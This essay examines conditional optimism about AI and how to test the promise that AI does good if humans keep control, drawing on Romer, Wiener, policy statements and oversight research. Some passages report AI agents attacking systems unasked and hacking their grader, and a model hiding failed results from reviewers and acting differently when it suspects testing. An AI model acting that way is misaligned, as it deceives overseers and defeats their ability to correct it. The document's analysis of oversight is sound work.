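# Conditional optimism about AI and how to check the conditions

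## What conditional optimism is and why human control is its usual condition

Conditional optimism is the view that an outcome will be good if people do certain things. Much of people's current optimism about artificial intelligence takes this form. They say AI will bring cures, wealth or knowledge, provided that humans keep some power over it. The requirement that humans keep this power is the claim's control condition. A good deal of policy now also depends on human oversight or control in some form, including the European Union's AI Act, the OECD's principles for AI and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

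### Romer's two children

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer compares complacent optimism to a child waiting for presents. Conditional optimism is like a child planning a treehouse, who reasons that with some wood, some nails and a few friends to help, "we can end up with something really cool." Romer first posted the comparison in 2016 and returned to it after winning a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. A conference paper on natural resources by Martin Stuermer and Gregor Schwerhoff prompted it. Over two centuries, annual extraction grew by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, yet prices show no long-run tendency to rise.

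Someone at the conference asked how such a hopeful history fits with the risk of harmful climate change. Romer's answer draws on his theory of growth, in which technological progress is "endogenous", meaning that it comes from things people do. The gains have been so large relative to the effort that progress looks effortless, which is how the first child sees it. The theory also implies that an inventor who makes fossil fuel cheaper to extract does harm, because emitters pay nothing for the greenhouse gases they release and the fuel's market price is already too low. Romer would start with a very low tax and commit to raising it "gradually but inexorably", whereas the textbook remedy is a single steep tax imposed at once. Innovators who expect the increases will stop looking for cheaper ways to extract fuel and start looking for ways to avoid the tax. Eventually the rate will be very high,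 but nobody will mind because nobody will be paying it.

Romer then states the condition and the conclusion separately, which lets a reader see where to challenge the claim. If governments adopt policies that start modestly, grow over time and steer innovation toward beneficial discoveries, then people can end extreme poverty, raise living standards for everyone and begin to reduce the damage they do to nature. The price record supports the middle step, that small incentives produce a lot of innovation, because firms kept finding better ways to extract resources with no realistic prospect of higher prices. It does not show that clean substitutes will come as easily. A closing note adds another condition, that other countries have to act too. Romer is "willing to bet" that this will be easier than most people think once the United States takes the lead.

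He also thinks conditional optimism motivates people better than pessimism, which he expects to lead to denial and procrastination. His example is the Club of Rome, which warned in the 1970s that fossil fuel was running out, when he thinks the real problem is that there is far too much of it. The example shows a mistaken forecast, but it is weak evidence about what motivates people to act.

Romer has applied the same idea to machines and jobs. In an interview with Brancaccio and Mehta (2018), *Why Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer sees the economy as a huge*, he recalled the fear a century ago that mechanization would destroy work. He said things went well "because we did things to make sure it turned out fine", above all through the high school movement, which aimed to give everyone the schooling that the new jobs required. Someone who sees only the good result will draw the wrong lesson. Economic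 historians can judge whether schooling deserves that much of the credit, but the condition itself is easy to check by counting pupils.

### Wiener and Samuel

People who are optimistic about automation have long made human control their usual condition. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), was at first a conditional optimist. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel recalled in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) that Wiener thought in 1952 that the machine age could be "one of the greatest flourishing of human prosperity and culture" if people accepted "the primacy of man over his means of production".

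Eight years later he doubted that people could keep that primacy. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine must always remain open to human interference because nothing can come out of it that its makers did not put in. His counterexample was a type of checkers program that learned from the record of its games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had written it. Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand any machine they build, but he worried that they might understand it only after it had finished its task, too late for criticism to matter. He argued that the slowness of human action is enough to cancel "effective control", just as a driver may react correctly but too late to avoid hitting a wall.

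Wiener's argument concerned feedback as well as speed, because people need to know what a machine is doing in order to control it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand up because they send back no information about the position of his body. Similarly, a working off switch is little use to an owner who doesn't know when to press it. In one of Wiener's examples, the sorcerer's apprentice could have drowned while searching his master's library for the spell to stop the broom. In another, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory example is more instructive because it shows that an owner can act too late even when nothing happens fast.

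Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". AI researchers now call the work of getting the purpose right "alignment". A control condition concerns the other safeguard, the ability to interfere. Wiener suspected that this ability would get harder to keep as machines got better, for the same reason that a slaveholder could not have a slave who was both fully intelligent and fully subservient.

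Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. This is a fair answer to anyone who fears that machines will develop desires of their own, but it doesn't address the case of the bottle factory, where machinery with no will ruins the owner by following its instructions exactly. "Subsidiary intentions" is a good description of that danger, since a programmer can write a rule without foreseeing everything that follows from it.

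Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he had not changed his mind by 1981, when he judged that Wiener's fears had been largely unjustified. Two decades without a catastrophe are some evidence for his view. But Samuel also observed that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realized, so the arrangement Wiener worried about had hardly been tested. Samuel's criticism of Wiener's earlier, more optimistic view from 1952 is more useful. He called it complacent because it rested partly on the belief that computers would always be severely limited compared with the brain. On that view, people stay in control at least partly because the machine is weak. Such control can fail as the machine improves, even if nobody changes a rule or removes a switch.

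### Three current claims

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which develops and sells the AI model Claude, so he has a commercial stake in AI's promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI, if "carefully wielded", could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and bring about "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". He says that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up, and that outside evaluators with access like that of employees must verify that the companies keep their safety commitments.

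Amodei gives two reasons for writing this in September 2026. The first is that since about that summer, AI has played a growing part in building the next generation of AI, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages.) The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

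Amodei (2026) had already expressed doubts about the condition in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it is "deeply unclear" whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it, though he believes people can prevail. The "powerful AI" he has in mind would work by itself on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, run as millions of copies and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Much of the promised benefit comes from these properties, but very similar ones led Wiener to expect people to lose control.

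Pope Leo XIV, who has no AI product to sell, addressed AI researchers at a Vatican meeting on 30 October 2026. The Pontifical Academy for Life organized the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) wants people to share AI's benefits of care, knowledge, tools and opportunity fairly, especially with those most in need. His control condition is that decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under human control that is, in translation, "effective, informed and responsible". He mentions the person whose name ends up on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, and who risks becoming a mere piece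 of data.

Those adjectives require more than a person's presence. An official who signs what the computer produces, without the facts or the power to change it, would not meet the standard. Leo XIV also differs from Amodei on why control is a condition. Amodei wants control mainly because losing it could bring disaster in place of the benefits. Leo thinks some decisions must never pass to a machine, and proof that the machine decides better would presumably not change his view. Evidence could still show whether the human control in a given office is effective and informed. Leo thinks many of the ethical principles are already known and the most urgent need is for institutions to apply them, with what the Associated Press quotes as "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability".

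The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of both utopian and catastrophic predictions about AI. In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and jobs to consist increasingly of specifying and supervising what AI does. They describe AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of", and they forecast that people can keep control without drastic policy or a technical breakthrough.

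On the problem of speed, they argue that few real tasks require superhuman reactions. When one does, as in nuclear reactor control, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts while people keep control of the whole. They also expect markets to encourage human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they expect regulation to strengthen that incentive. Their argument does not cover military AI.

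Narayanan and Kapoor thought that the automation of AI research was more likely to increase gradually than to jump suddenly, whereas Amodei reports drastic acceleration within a few months. His report does not settle whether "we can remain in control", because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when organizations put it to use, and that organizations change slowly. But it does mean that this prediction needs to be checked again as the systems change.

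### In, on and out of the loop

"Control" means different things in these claims. Amodei means control over the pace of a whole industry, Leo means control over single decisions about a person, and Narayanan and Kapoor mean control over the daily running of deployed systems. The last two kinds have a standard vocabulary, based on a loop in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. For example, a banking app prepares a transfer, then waits for the customer to press "confirm". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Supermarket self-checkouts scan and charge by themselves while one attendant watches several of them. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the action. Anti-lock brakes release and grip many times a second,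 and the driver cannot approve or stop any single pulse. The brakes have a narrow purpose and engineers have tested them thoroughly, so here people rely on Wiener's other safeguard.

The overseer is the person or team whose job is to monitor a system and intervene. Overriding the system means rejecting or changing its output, as the attendant does when cancelling a wrong charge. The same AI agent can work under any of the three arrangements if its permissions and the person's role change. An agent that books travel might show the traveller an itinerary and wait for approval, make the bookings while the traveller watches and can stop it, or do everything overnight and report in the morning.

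In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call "human in the loop" "one particular oversight model, and an extreme one", though people often use the term for human oversight in general. Having a person approve every action uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. In most settings, they argue, the reviewer therefore starts approving actions without real scrutiny, or the careful firm loses out to a rival with a less safe system. If reviewers do this, an organization can formally have a human in the loop while no person is making the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on auditing, on monitoring that calls in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and on circuit breakers, which halt operations automatically once a measurement passes a safety threshold.

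The condition that humans stay in control of AI is harder to check than Romer's. Anyone can look up whether a government has passed a tax on greenhouse gases and how fast the rate is rising. Control over an AI system is an ability, and on most days nobody has to use it. A reviewer who approves every output because every output is sound leaves the same record as one who approves every output without reading it. So when someone promises that AI will do great good if humans stay in control, it is unclear how anyone would know whether the condition holds.

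## Writing the claim so that it could turn out false

Someone who says that AI will do great good provided that humans stay in control may be making up to three claims. The first is that AI will do great good if humans stay in control, which makes control what logicians call a "sufficient" condition, one that is enough to bring about the result. The second is that AI will do great good only if humans stay in control, which makes control a "necessary" condition, one the result cannot happen without. The third is a forecast that humans will stay in control.

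Ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish sufficient conditions from necessary ones. A parent who says "you can have ice cream if you finish your peas" literally says only that finishing the peas is sufficient, but a child understands that it is necessary too. People also often imply that a condition will be met without saying so. In a transcript that the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) posted as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister tells a parliamentary committee that AI will make "huge societal gains" in the next decade, and that humans "have to remain in control of this technology". The prediction of gains is not made conditional on control, and a person can demand control while expecting humans to lose it.

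Burnham read out such a warning at the same hearing. It came from the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who direct the government body that tests advanced AI. They call themselves "highly uncertain", but believe that if development continues as it is now, AI could improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it.

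Each statement needs its own evidence. Suppose a hospital tries an AI system that proposes drug doses. A doctor approves every dose, and the patients do better than before. This supports the sufficiency claim, at least for that hospital, but not the necessity claim, because no patient received a dose without a doctor's approval. To test necessity, the hospital would have to let the system act alone in some cases, perhaps a random half of the low-risk ones, and compare the results. Neither trial tests the forecast. Somebody would have to go back a year later and check whether the doctors, who may now have twice as many patients, still read what they approve.

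Different evidence would refute each statement. If the doctors keep control and the system harms patients anyway, the sufficiency claim is false. If the doctors stop paying attention and the patients do just as well, the necessity claim is false. The forecast is false as soon as the doctors stop paying attention, whatever happens to the patients. Anti-lock brakes already refute the necessity claim as a general rule about machines, since they save lives without a human in the loop. This kind of evidence can't refute Pope Leo XIV's version, because he considers human control part of the good outcome as well as a means to it.

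An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree on the sufficiency claim and differ only on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy, and de Zoete and Burnikell are much less sure. The two pairs could still agree about how much good AI would do under control, so a debate between them could focus on the evidence about oversight.

### How much depends on the forecast

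Let p be the probability that the control condition holds. The expected value of going ahead is then

expected value = p × (value if the condition holds) + (1 − p) × (value if it fails)

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run part of the economy. It values the result at +100 if people keep control and −300 if they lose it, and it values leaving things as they are at 0. If p is the probability that people keep control, the expected value of going ahead is 100p − 300(1 − p), or 400p − 300. This is zero when p is 0.75, so the government should go ahead if p is higher than that and leave things as they are if it is lower.

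| Probability that people keep control | Expected value if failure costs 300 | Expected value if failure costs 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +80 | +50 |
| 0.90 | +60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +20 | −100 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −150 |
| 0.70 | −20 | −200 |
| 0.60 | −60 | −300 |

An adviser who puts p at 0.8 will recommend the project and one who puts it at 0.7 will oppose it, though they agree about everything else. Both would probably struggle to defend that ten-point difference without having measured anything. The break-even probability is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so it rises as failure gets worse. If the loss from failure is nine times the gain from success, p has to be at least 0.9.

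The sufficiency claim is about the +100 in the formula, the necessity claim is about the −300, and the forecast is about p. If losing control would still leave the country with +20, the project would be worth having at any value of p. People would still prefer to keep control, but they would have no reason to delay the project over it.

Public figures sometimes give probabilities, but it can be hard to tell which statement a number belongs to. Virgin Radio Dubai's *Developers, governments agree on testing to help manage AI risks* reports that Elon Musk said after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that AI was "80 per cent likely to be good, and 20 per cent bad", and that things should turn out as people want if they are careful about the bad part. The 80 percent may already assume that people are careful. If so, it is the probability of a good result given care, and the probability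 of both care and a good result also depends on how likely people are to be careful. If that chance is 70 percent, the probability of both is 56 percent (0.8 × 0.7).

AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, believes there is a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years. If we treat that as roughly a 10 percent chance of the bad outcome, the gamble is worth taking only if extinction is less than nine times as bad as success is good. Most people would probably think extinction is much worse than that.

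We can use the same arithmetic to work out how much checking is worth. Suppose the government in the invented case thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6. The average is 0.75, so the expected gain from going ahead is zero. Now suppose it could first run a test that revealed the right figure. At 0.9 it would go ahead and expect to gain 60, and at 0.6 it would hold back and gain nothing. The average of 60 and 0 is 30, so the government should be willing to give up as much as 30 for the test, nearly a third of the whole prize.

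This is a simplification. Control comes in degrees, nobody has a trustworthy figure for the −300, and some people will refuse to average a gain against a loss that can't be recovered. They would want p to be well above the break-even point, which makes it more important to know p.

### Four ways to avoid being wrong

Nobody can estimate p for a condition without a way to tell whether it holds. Often there is no way to tell, usually because the condition has no threshold. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt an agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact. Developers would have to be "quick to report incidents", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The same announcement describes a cyber security bill under which organizations must report serious attacks within 24 hours. An organization that reported after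 three days would break the bill's rule, but it could still argue that it had been quick. Donald Trump's condition was even vaguer. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and he mentioned a high IQ without giving a number, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

A condition can also be circular. A welfare agency might promise that its fraud-detection software will treat people fairly as long as officials exercise "meaningful" control over it. If the software then wrongly cuts off 2,000 families, the agency can answer that the officials who approved the cuts can't have been exercising meaningful control, or they would have noticed. No injustice could count against the promise, because the agency could treat every injustice as proof that the condition had lapsed. A legal definition of "meaningful"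 helps only if an inspector can apply it before learning the outcome.

Sometimes people add exceptions to a clear standard only after they fail to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), in its account of "other things being equal" clauses, includes an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. He imagines a person who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and adds an exception after each failure, such as not on this track or not on sunny Tuesdays in March. Similarly, an AI company might promise that its reviewers will catch 95 percent of errors, find that they catch 80 percent, and then explain that it never meant to include errors in languages other than English. It may have a good reason for leaving them out, but it should have given that reason before anyone counted the errors.

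Finally, a condition may have no date and nobody responsible for it. The core principle of Burnham's proposal is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Nobody in particular is responsible for keeping control under this principle, and there is no date on which anyone has to show that they have it. If control turns out to be missing, the people who promised it can say that they are working on it.

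### Provisos in science

Philosophers of science have found the same problem in theories far more precise than anything in AI policy. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, gives the example of a bar magnet broken in two. If the halves are hung close together on long threads, the theory of magnetism predicts that they will swing into a straight line. They won't do so in a strong draught or near another powerful magnet, and the theory doesn't rule out either. The prediction depends on the assumption, usually left unstated, that only the known factors matter in the case at hand. Hempel calls such assumptions provisos. Because of them, a failed prediction doesn't refute a theory by itself, since a defender can always blame a factor that nobody listed.

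Sometimes the defender is right. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers conjectured that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and the discovery of Neptune proved them right. Imre Lakatos, who wrote about this problem in 1970, called the adjustable assumptions around a theory its auxiliary hypotheses. He thought it reasonable to change them to save a theory if the change led to new predictions and some of these came true. The extra planet met his standard because astronomers could look for it with a telescope, and they found it.

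Hempel also describes a dispute between Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft. Millikan measured the electric charge on tiny oil drops and found that it was always a whole multiple of one smallest charge. Ehrenhaft ran similar experiments and found much smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that they had partly evaporated, or that the battery had run down. Ehrenhaft tried hard to exclude such causes and still found the smaller charges, which others generally could not reproduce and nobody ever fully explained. Millikan won the argument and a Nobel prize, although he had left deviant measurements in his own notebooks out of print, sometimes without even guessing at what had gone wrong. He was right about the electron, but a company that treated its oversight records this way would not deserve trust. Hempel concludes that scientists cannot routinely blame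 failed predictions on an unspecified proviso, because a theory defended that way would no longer predict anything.

The problem is often put as a dilemma, which goes back to *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (Lange, 1993). Economists say that the price of a good falls when its supply rises. Taken strictly, this is false, because there are exceptions. If we add "unless something interferes", it risks meaning only that the price will fall unless it doesn't. The same dilemma applies to the claim that AI does good under human control, which is false if taken strictly and risks being empty if qualified in this way.

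One solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey, is to require anyone who uses the hedge to excuse a failure to name a cause for which there is evidence other than the failure itself. The welfare agency could do this if its logs showed that officials had spent two seconds on each file. But John Earman and John Roberts showed that this requirement also protects false laws, such as "all spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal". When a wooden ball fails to conduct, its molecular structure independently explains the failure, so the law survives. Claims about human oversight can be protected in the same way, because after almost any accident investigators can find a tired reviewer, a confusing screen or a training course that someone missed.

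Naming the excuses in advance is safer. The list can't be complete, because nobody could write down everything that might stop a bird from flying. Lange argues that scientists need to allow only for interference common enough and large enough to matter for their purposes. An economist needn't add "unless a comet destroys all life on Earth" to a statement about prices. For a control condition, the person making the promise can list a few acceptable excuses, such as a power cut, and agree that every other failure counts against the promise. If the excuses turn out to be badly chosen, the next version can have a better list, but the new list should not apply to results already in.

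A randomized comparison doesn't need such a list. If the hospital randomly chooses which doses a doctor reviews, tired staff and unusual patients will be about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the review. This method only works when there are many similar cases and an error does limited harm, so nobody can use it to find out whether civilization would survive losing control of AI.

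### Rewriting a guardrail

The Manchester Compact, as published by the Prime Minister's Office, has four guardrails. The first is that "AI does what we want" and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The second is that developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks. The fourth is that the public can feel confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and kept out of the reach of bad actors. A pollster could already measure that confidence, but people can be confident in an unsafe system.

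Starting with loose wording has some advantages. Burnham told the committee that the principles were the start of a conversation, so that "we are all talking the same language", according to the transcript from Byrne. Many governments could object to a number in the first draft, and it could commit them to a poor measure before anyone had tried it, or to a standard that nobody can meet. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

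But vague words also let governments sign without agreeing. G20 ministers unanimously endorsed a declaration on AI in September 2026, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* says it rests on "a fragile strategic detente, not an ideological alignment". After the Bletchley summit in 2023, the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* that it remained to be seen how the agreed words would become specific policies. Britain is now starting with principles again, which is reasonable if there is a deadline for the details. The first draft has one, since the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact in November 2027, though he accepts that the world can't wait that long to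 act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Replacing the first guardrail's vague terms one at a time can make it testable. "We" is the vaguest, because a developer, a government and a customer may want different things from the same model. The developer is a sensible choice, since it can stop its own agents. "AI" is too broad, since it includes even spam filters. Burnham's main worry is AI that builds more AI, so the rule can start with changes that agents make to the systems used for training and testing models. "Going wrong" has to mean something a person could recognize in the records, such as an agent acting outside its written permissions or reporting a result that doesn't match the logs. False reporting is a realistic worry, because according to Faisal the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding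 failed results from reviewers. "Step in" needs a time limit, and "can tell" needs a catch rate, which is the share of a system's harmful errors that its overseers detect and stop.

With invented numbers, the guardrail might then read:

> This rule applies to every company that trains frontier AI models. It covers any action by which an AI agent changes the code, permissions or monitoring of a system that trains or tests such models. An agent "oversteps" if it acts outside the written permissions for its task or reports a result that doesn't match the logs. Between 1 July and 30 September 2027, and in every quarter after that, outside evaluators will plant 400 oversteps among the agents' ordinary work without telling the company's staff when. The staff must halt at least 380 of them, each within 15 minutes of the action. The evaluators will also examine 10,000 real actions, chosen at random,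 and must find no more than 10 oversteps. The company's head of safety will publish both counts within 30 days. A company fails if it misses either target or publishes no counts, unless the cause was a power or network failure that also stopped the agents.

The 400 planted cases test the second half of the guardrail, about noticing and stepping in, and the 10,000 real actions test the first half, about AI doing what people want. Real work is better evidence for the first half because a model may behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it, and Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra suspected this in 85 percent of the institute's runs. The first results would be due at the end of October 2027, shortly before the leaders meet. The 15-minute limit is a guess. The right limit depends on how fast an overstep can do harm, and for some actions even one minute would be too long.

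A company could easily fail this test. The institute also tried GPT-6.2 Astra as a reviewer of other transcripts, and it missed known safety violations in 19 percent of them. When the testers included the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, it missed violations in 51 percent. If a company relied only on such a reviewer, and the planted oversteps were about as hard to spot, it would catch about 324 of the 400 at the lower error rate and 196 at the higher one, both short of the 380 it needs.

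A company could also meet the condition and still be in danger. Suppose its agents take a million actions of this kind in a quarter. At the permitted rate of one in a thousand, they overstep 1,000 times. If the staff halt 95 percent of these in time, 50 get through. That might be tolerable if each one is a small bug that somebody fixes the following week, but not if a single one could switch off the monitoring for all the rest.

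## Defining what the human must be able to do

A catch rate shows how often overseers succeed, but an employer who wants to raise it also has to know whether they need more time, information or authority. Researchers and lawmakers have each written several definitions of what an overseer must be able to do, and these are easier to compare when applied to a single case.

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI software to check claims against employers' wage records and flag any that look fraudulent. The software flags a cleaner because his wage record for March shows twice the income he declared. He earned what he declared, but his employer paid February's wages late, so the March record includes two months' pay. An officer reviews the flag. If she confirms it, the agency stops his benefits, and if she clears it, they continue.

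The European Commission gives a similar example in draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarized in *Essential Services Spotlight*. The Commission counts fraud-flagging software as high-risk even though a human case handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent, because a flag alone can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

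Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, meaning she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, meaning she knows enough to see the risk and how to avert it. She must have self-control, so she can decide on an action and carry it out. And she must have fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly.

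The cleaner can lose his benefits if any one of these is missing. The officer might clear the flag only for the software to raise it again that night, which would make her button what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Her screen might show a risk score of 87 but not the dates of the wage payments. She might be on her sixtieth file of the day and no longer able to concentrate. Or her manager might reward staff for the money they save, so clearing a flag counts against her. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where the person responsible for preventing unfairness is also the manager who must invite only the best candidates.

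This is clearly better than asking whether oversight is "meaningful", because an inspector can check most of it before anything goes wrong. The inspector can clear a test flag and see whether it stays cleared, look at what the screen shows, and read the manager's targets. It is harder to decide how much the overseer needs of each thing. Sterz and colleagues think an overseer knows enough if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. The agency could then conclude after any mistake that the officer hadn't known enough, which would make the promise circular again. They keep words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, since someone watching a factory robot needs different powers from someone checking university admissions. They also leave open how effective the oversight must be for a given job.

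### Tracking and tracing

An officer's abilities are only part of the arrangement, which also includes the software, its designers and the managers who bought it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines control for the whole arrangement. The paper is about autonomous weapons, for which many governments had endorsed "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant.

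Their first condition is "tracking". A system under meaningful human control responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and would respond differently if those facts or reasons were different. They adapt this from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if he wouldn't believe it if it were false. One of their examples is an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

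The benefits software may have the same fault. If past fraudsters often had irregular pay, it may have learned to flag irregular pay, and may have flagged the cleaner for that alone, just as the husky was misclassified because of the snow. The agency could test for this before anyone loses money. It could take 200 flagged claims, add an innocent explanation to each record, such as a late payment, and count how many flags disappear. It could then take 200 honest claims, add a hidden second job to each, and count how many flags appear.

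The second condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and why others might rightly blame them for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink. Similarly, if the officer has no way to check a flag, responsibility may trace back to the manager who bought the software and set her quota.

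These conditions don't require a human in the loop. Anti-lock brakes could meet both, since they respond to the driver's reason for braking and their engineers understand them. An office where someone signs every decision could still fail both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals. Software that cuts off poor families exactly as a government intends would be under control. They regard control as necessary for a good system but not sufficient, so a promise that AI will do good as long as humans control it goes further than their claim.

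They also leave some important things unmeasured. They say people may need to set "a reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system must track reasons, but don't propose one. People can also disagree about whose reasons are relevant. A finance minister may want the software to recover money, while the cleaner's lawyer wants it to pay people what the law entitles them to. "In a position to understand" is also a weak requirement, since it might cover a designer who could have found out what the software was doing but never looked.

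### Handover, error detection and synergy

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this.

The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches a case it can't handle. For example, software that can't read a claimant's foreign payslips might pass the file to the officer. Sterz and colleagues describe a principled way to do this, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine goes ahead with it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks this produces more accurate decisions. But handover doesn't help the cleaner, because the software is confident about his case.

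He needs error detection, which means the officer notices when a confident flag is wrong and overrides it. The most demanding standard is synergy, which means she overrules wrong flags and accepts right ones often enough that she and the software do better together than either would separately.

An overseer can be good at error detection without achieving synergy. Suppose the software flags 1,000 claims, 800 fraudulent and 200 honest. Ana, an officer, clears 150 of the honest claims but also 200 of the fraudulent ones. Her colleague Piet, given the same files, clears 120 honest claims and 30 fraudulent ones.

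| Who decides | Honest claimants cut off | Fraudulent claims paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Software and Ana | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Software and Piet | 80 | 30 | 110 |

Ana has the better catch rate, 75 percent to Piet's 60, yet the agency makes more errors with her than with no reviewer. That total treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it doesn't prove that Piet is the better overseer. Most people would probably rather pay a fraudster than cut off an honest family. If cutting off an honest claimant is six times as bad, Ana does slightly better than Piet, with a weighted error total of 500 to his 510, and both do far better than the software alone, at 1,200. So the agency has to decide how to weigh the two errors before it can say whether its oversight works. A full test of synergy would also need to measure how well Ana and Piet do without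 the software.

The same problem affects any rule that counts only catches. A company required to halt 380 of 400 planted oversteps could pass by halting everything its agents do, so such a rule also needs a limit on false alarms.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for signals. The right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In the cleaner's case, the crucial signal is the date on a wage payment. The agency could fail to show the date, bury it on the fourth screen, or show it to an officer who doesn't know that employers sometimes pay late.

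Other signals don't show up in any single file. If the software flags shift workers three times as often as office workers with similar claims, the officer can't see this from the cleaner's record, however carefully she reads it. An agency that relies only on its case officers has nobody in a position to notice such a biased pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs and "systemic" oversight, in which people look at many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. They add a layer for compliance staff, who enforce laws and contracts.

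### How oversight differs from control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight", terms that many people use interchangeably. It defines control as operational and happening before or during an action. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and policy. Oversight can find failures, repair damage and give people reasons to do better, but it can prevent a failure only by triggering some form of control.

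Requiring the software to wait two weeks after a warning letter before stopping anyone's benefits is a form of control, and so is the officer's power to block a stoppage before it takes effect. A monthly audit of stopped payments and the cleaner's right to appeal are forms of oversight. The difference matters to the cleaner because an audit in May may get his money back, but not in time to pay his April rent.

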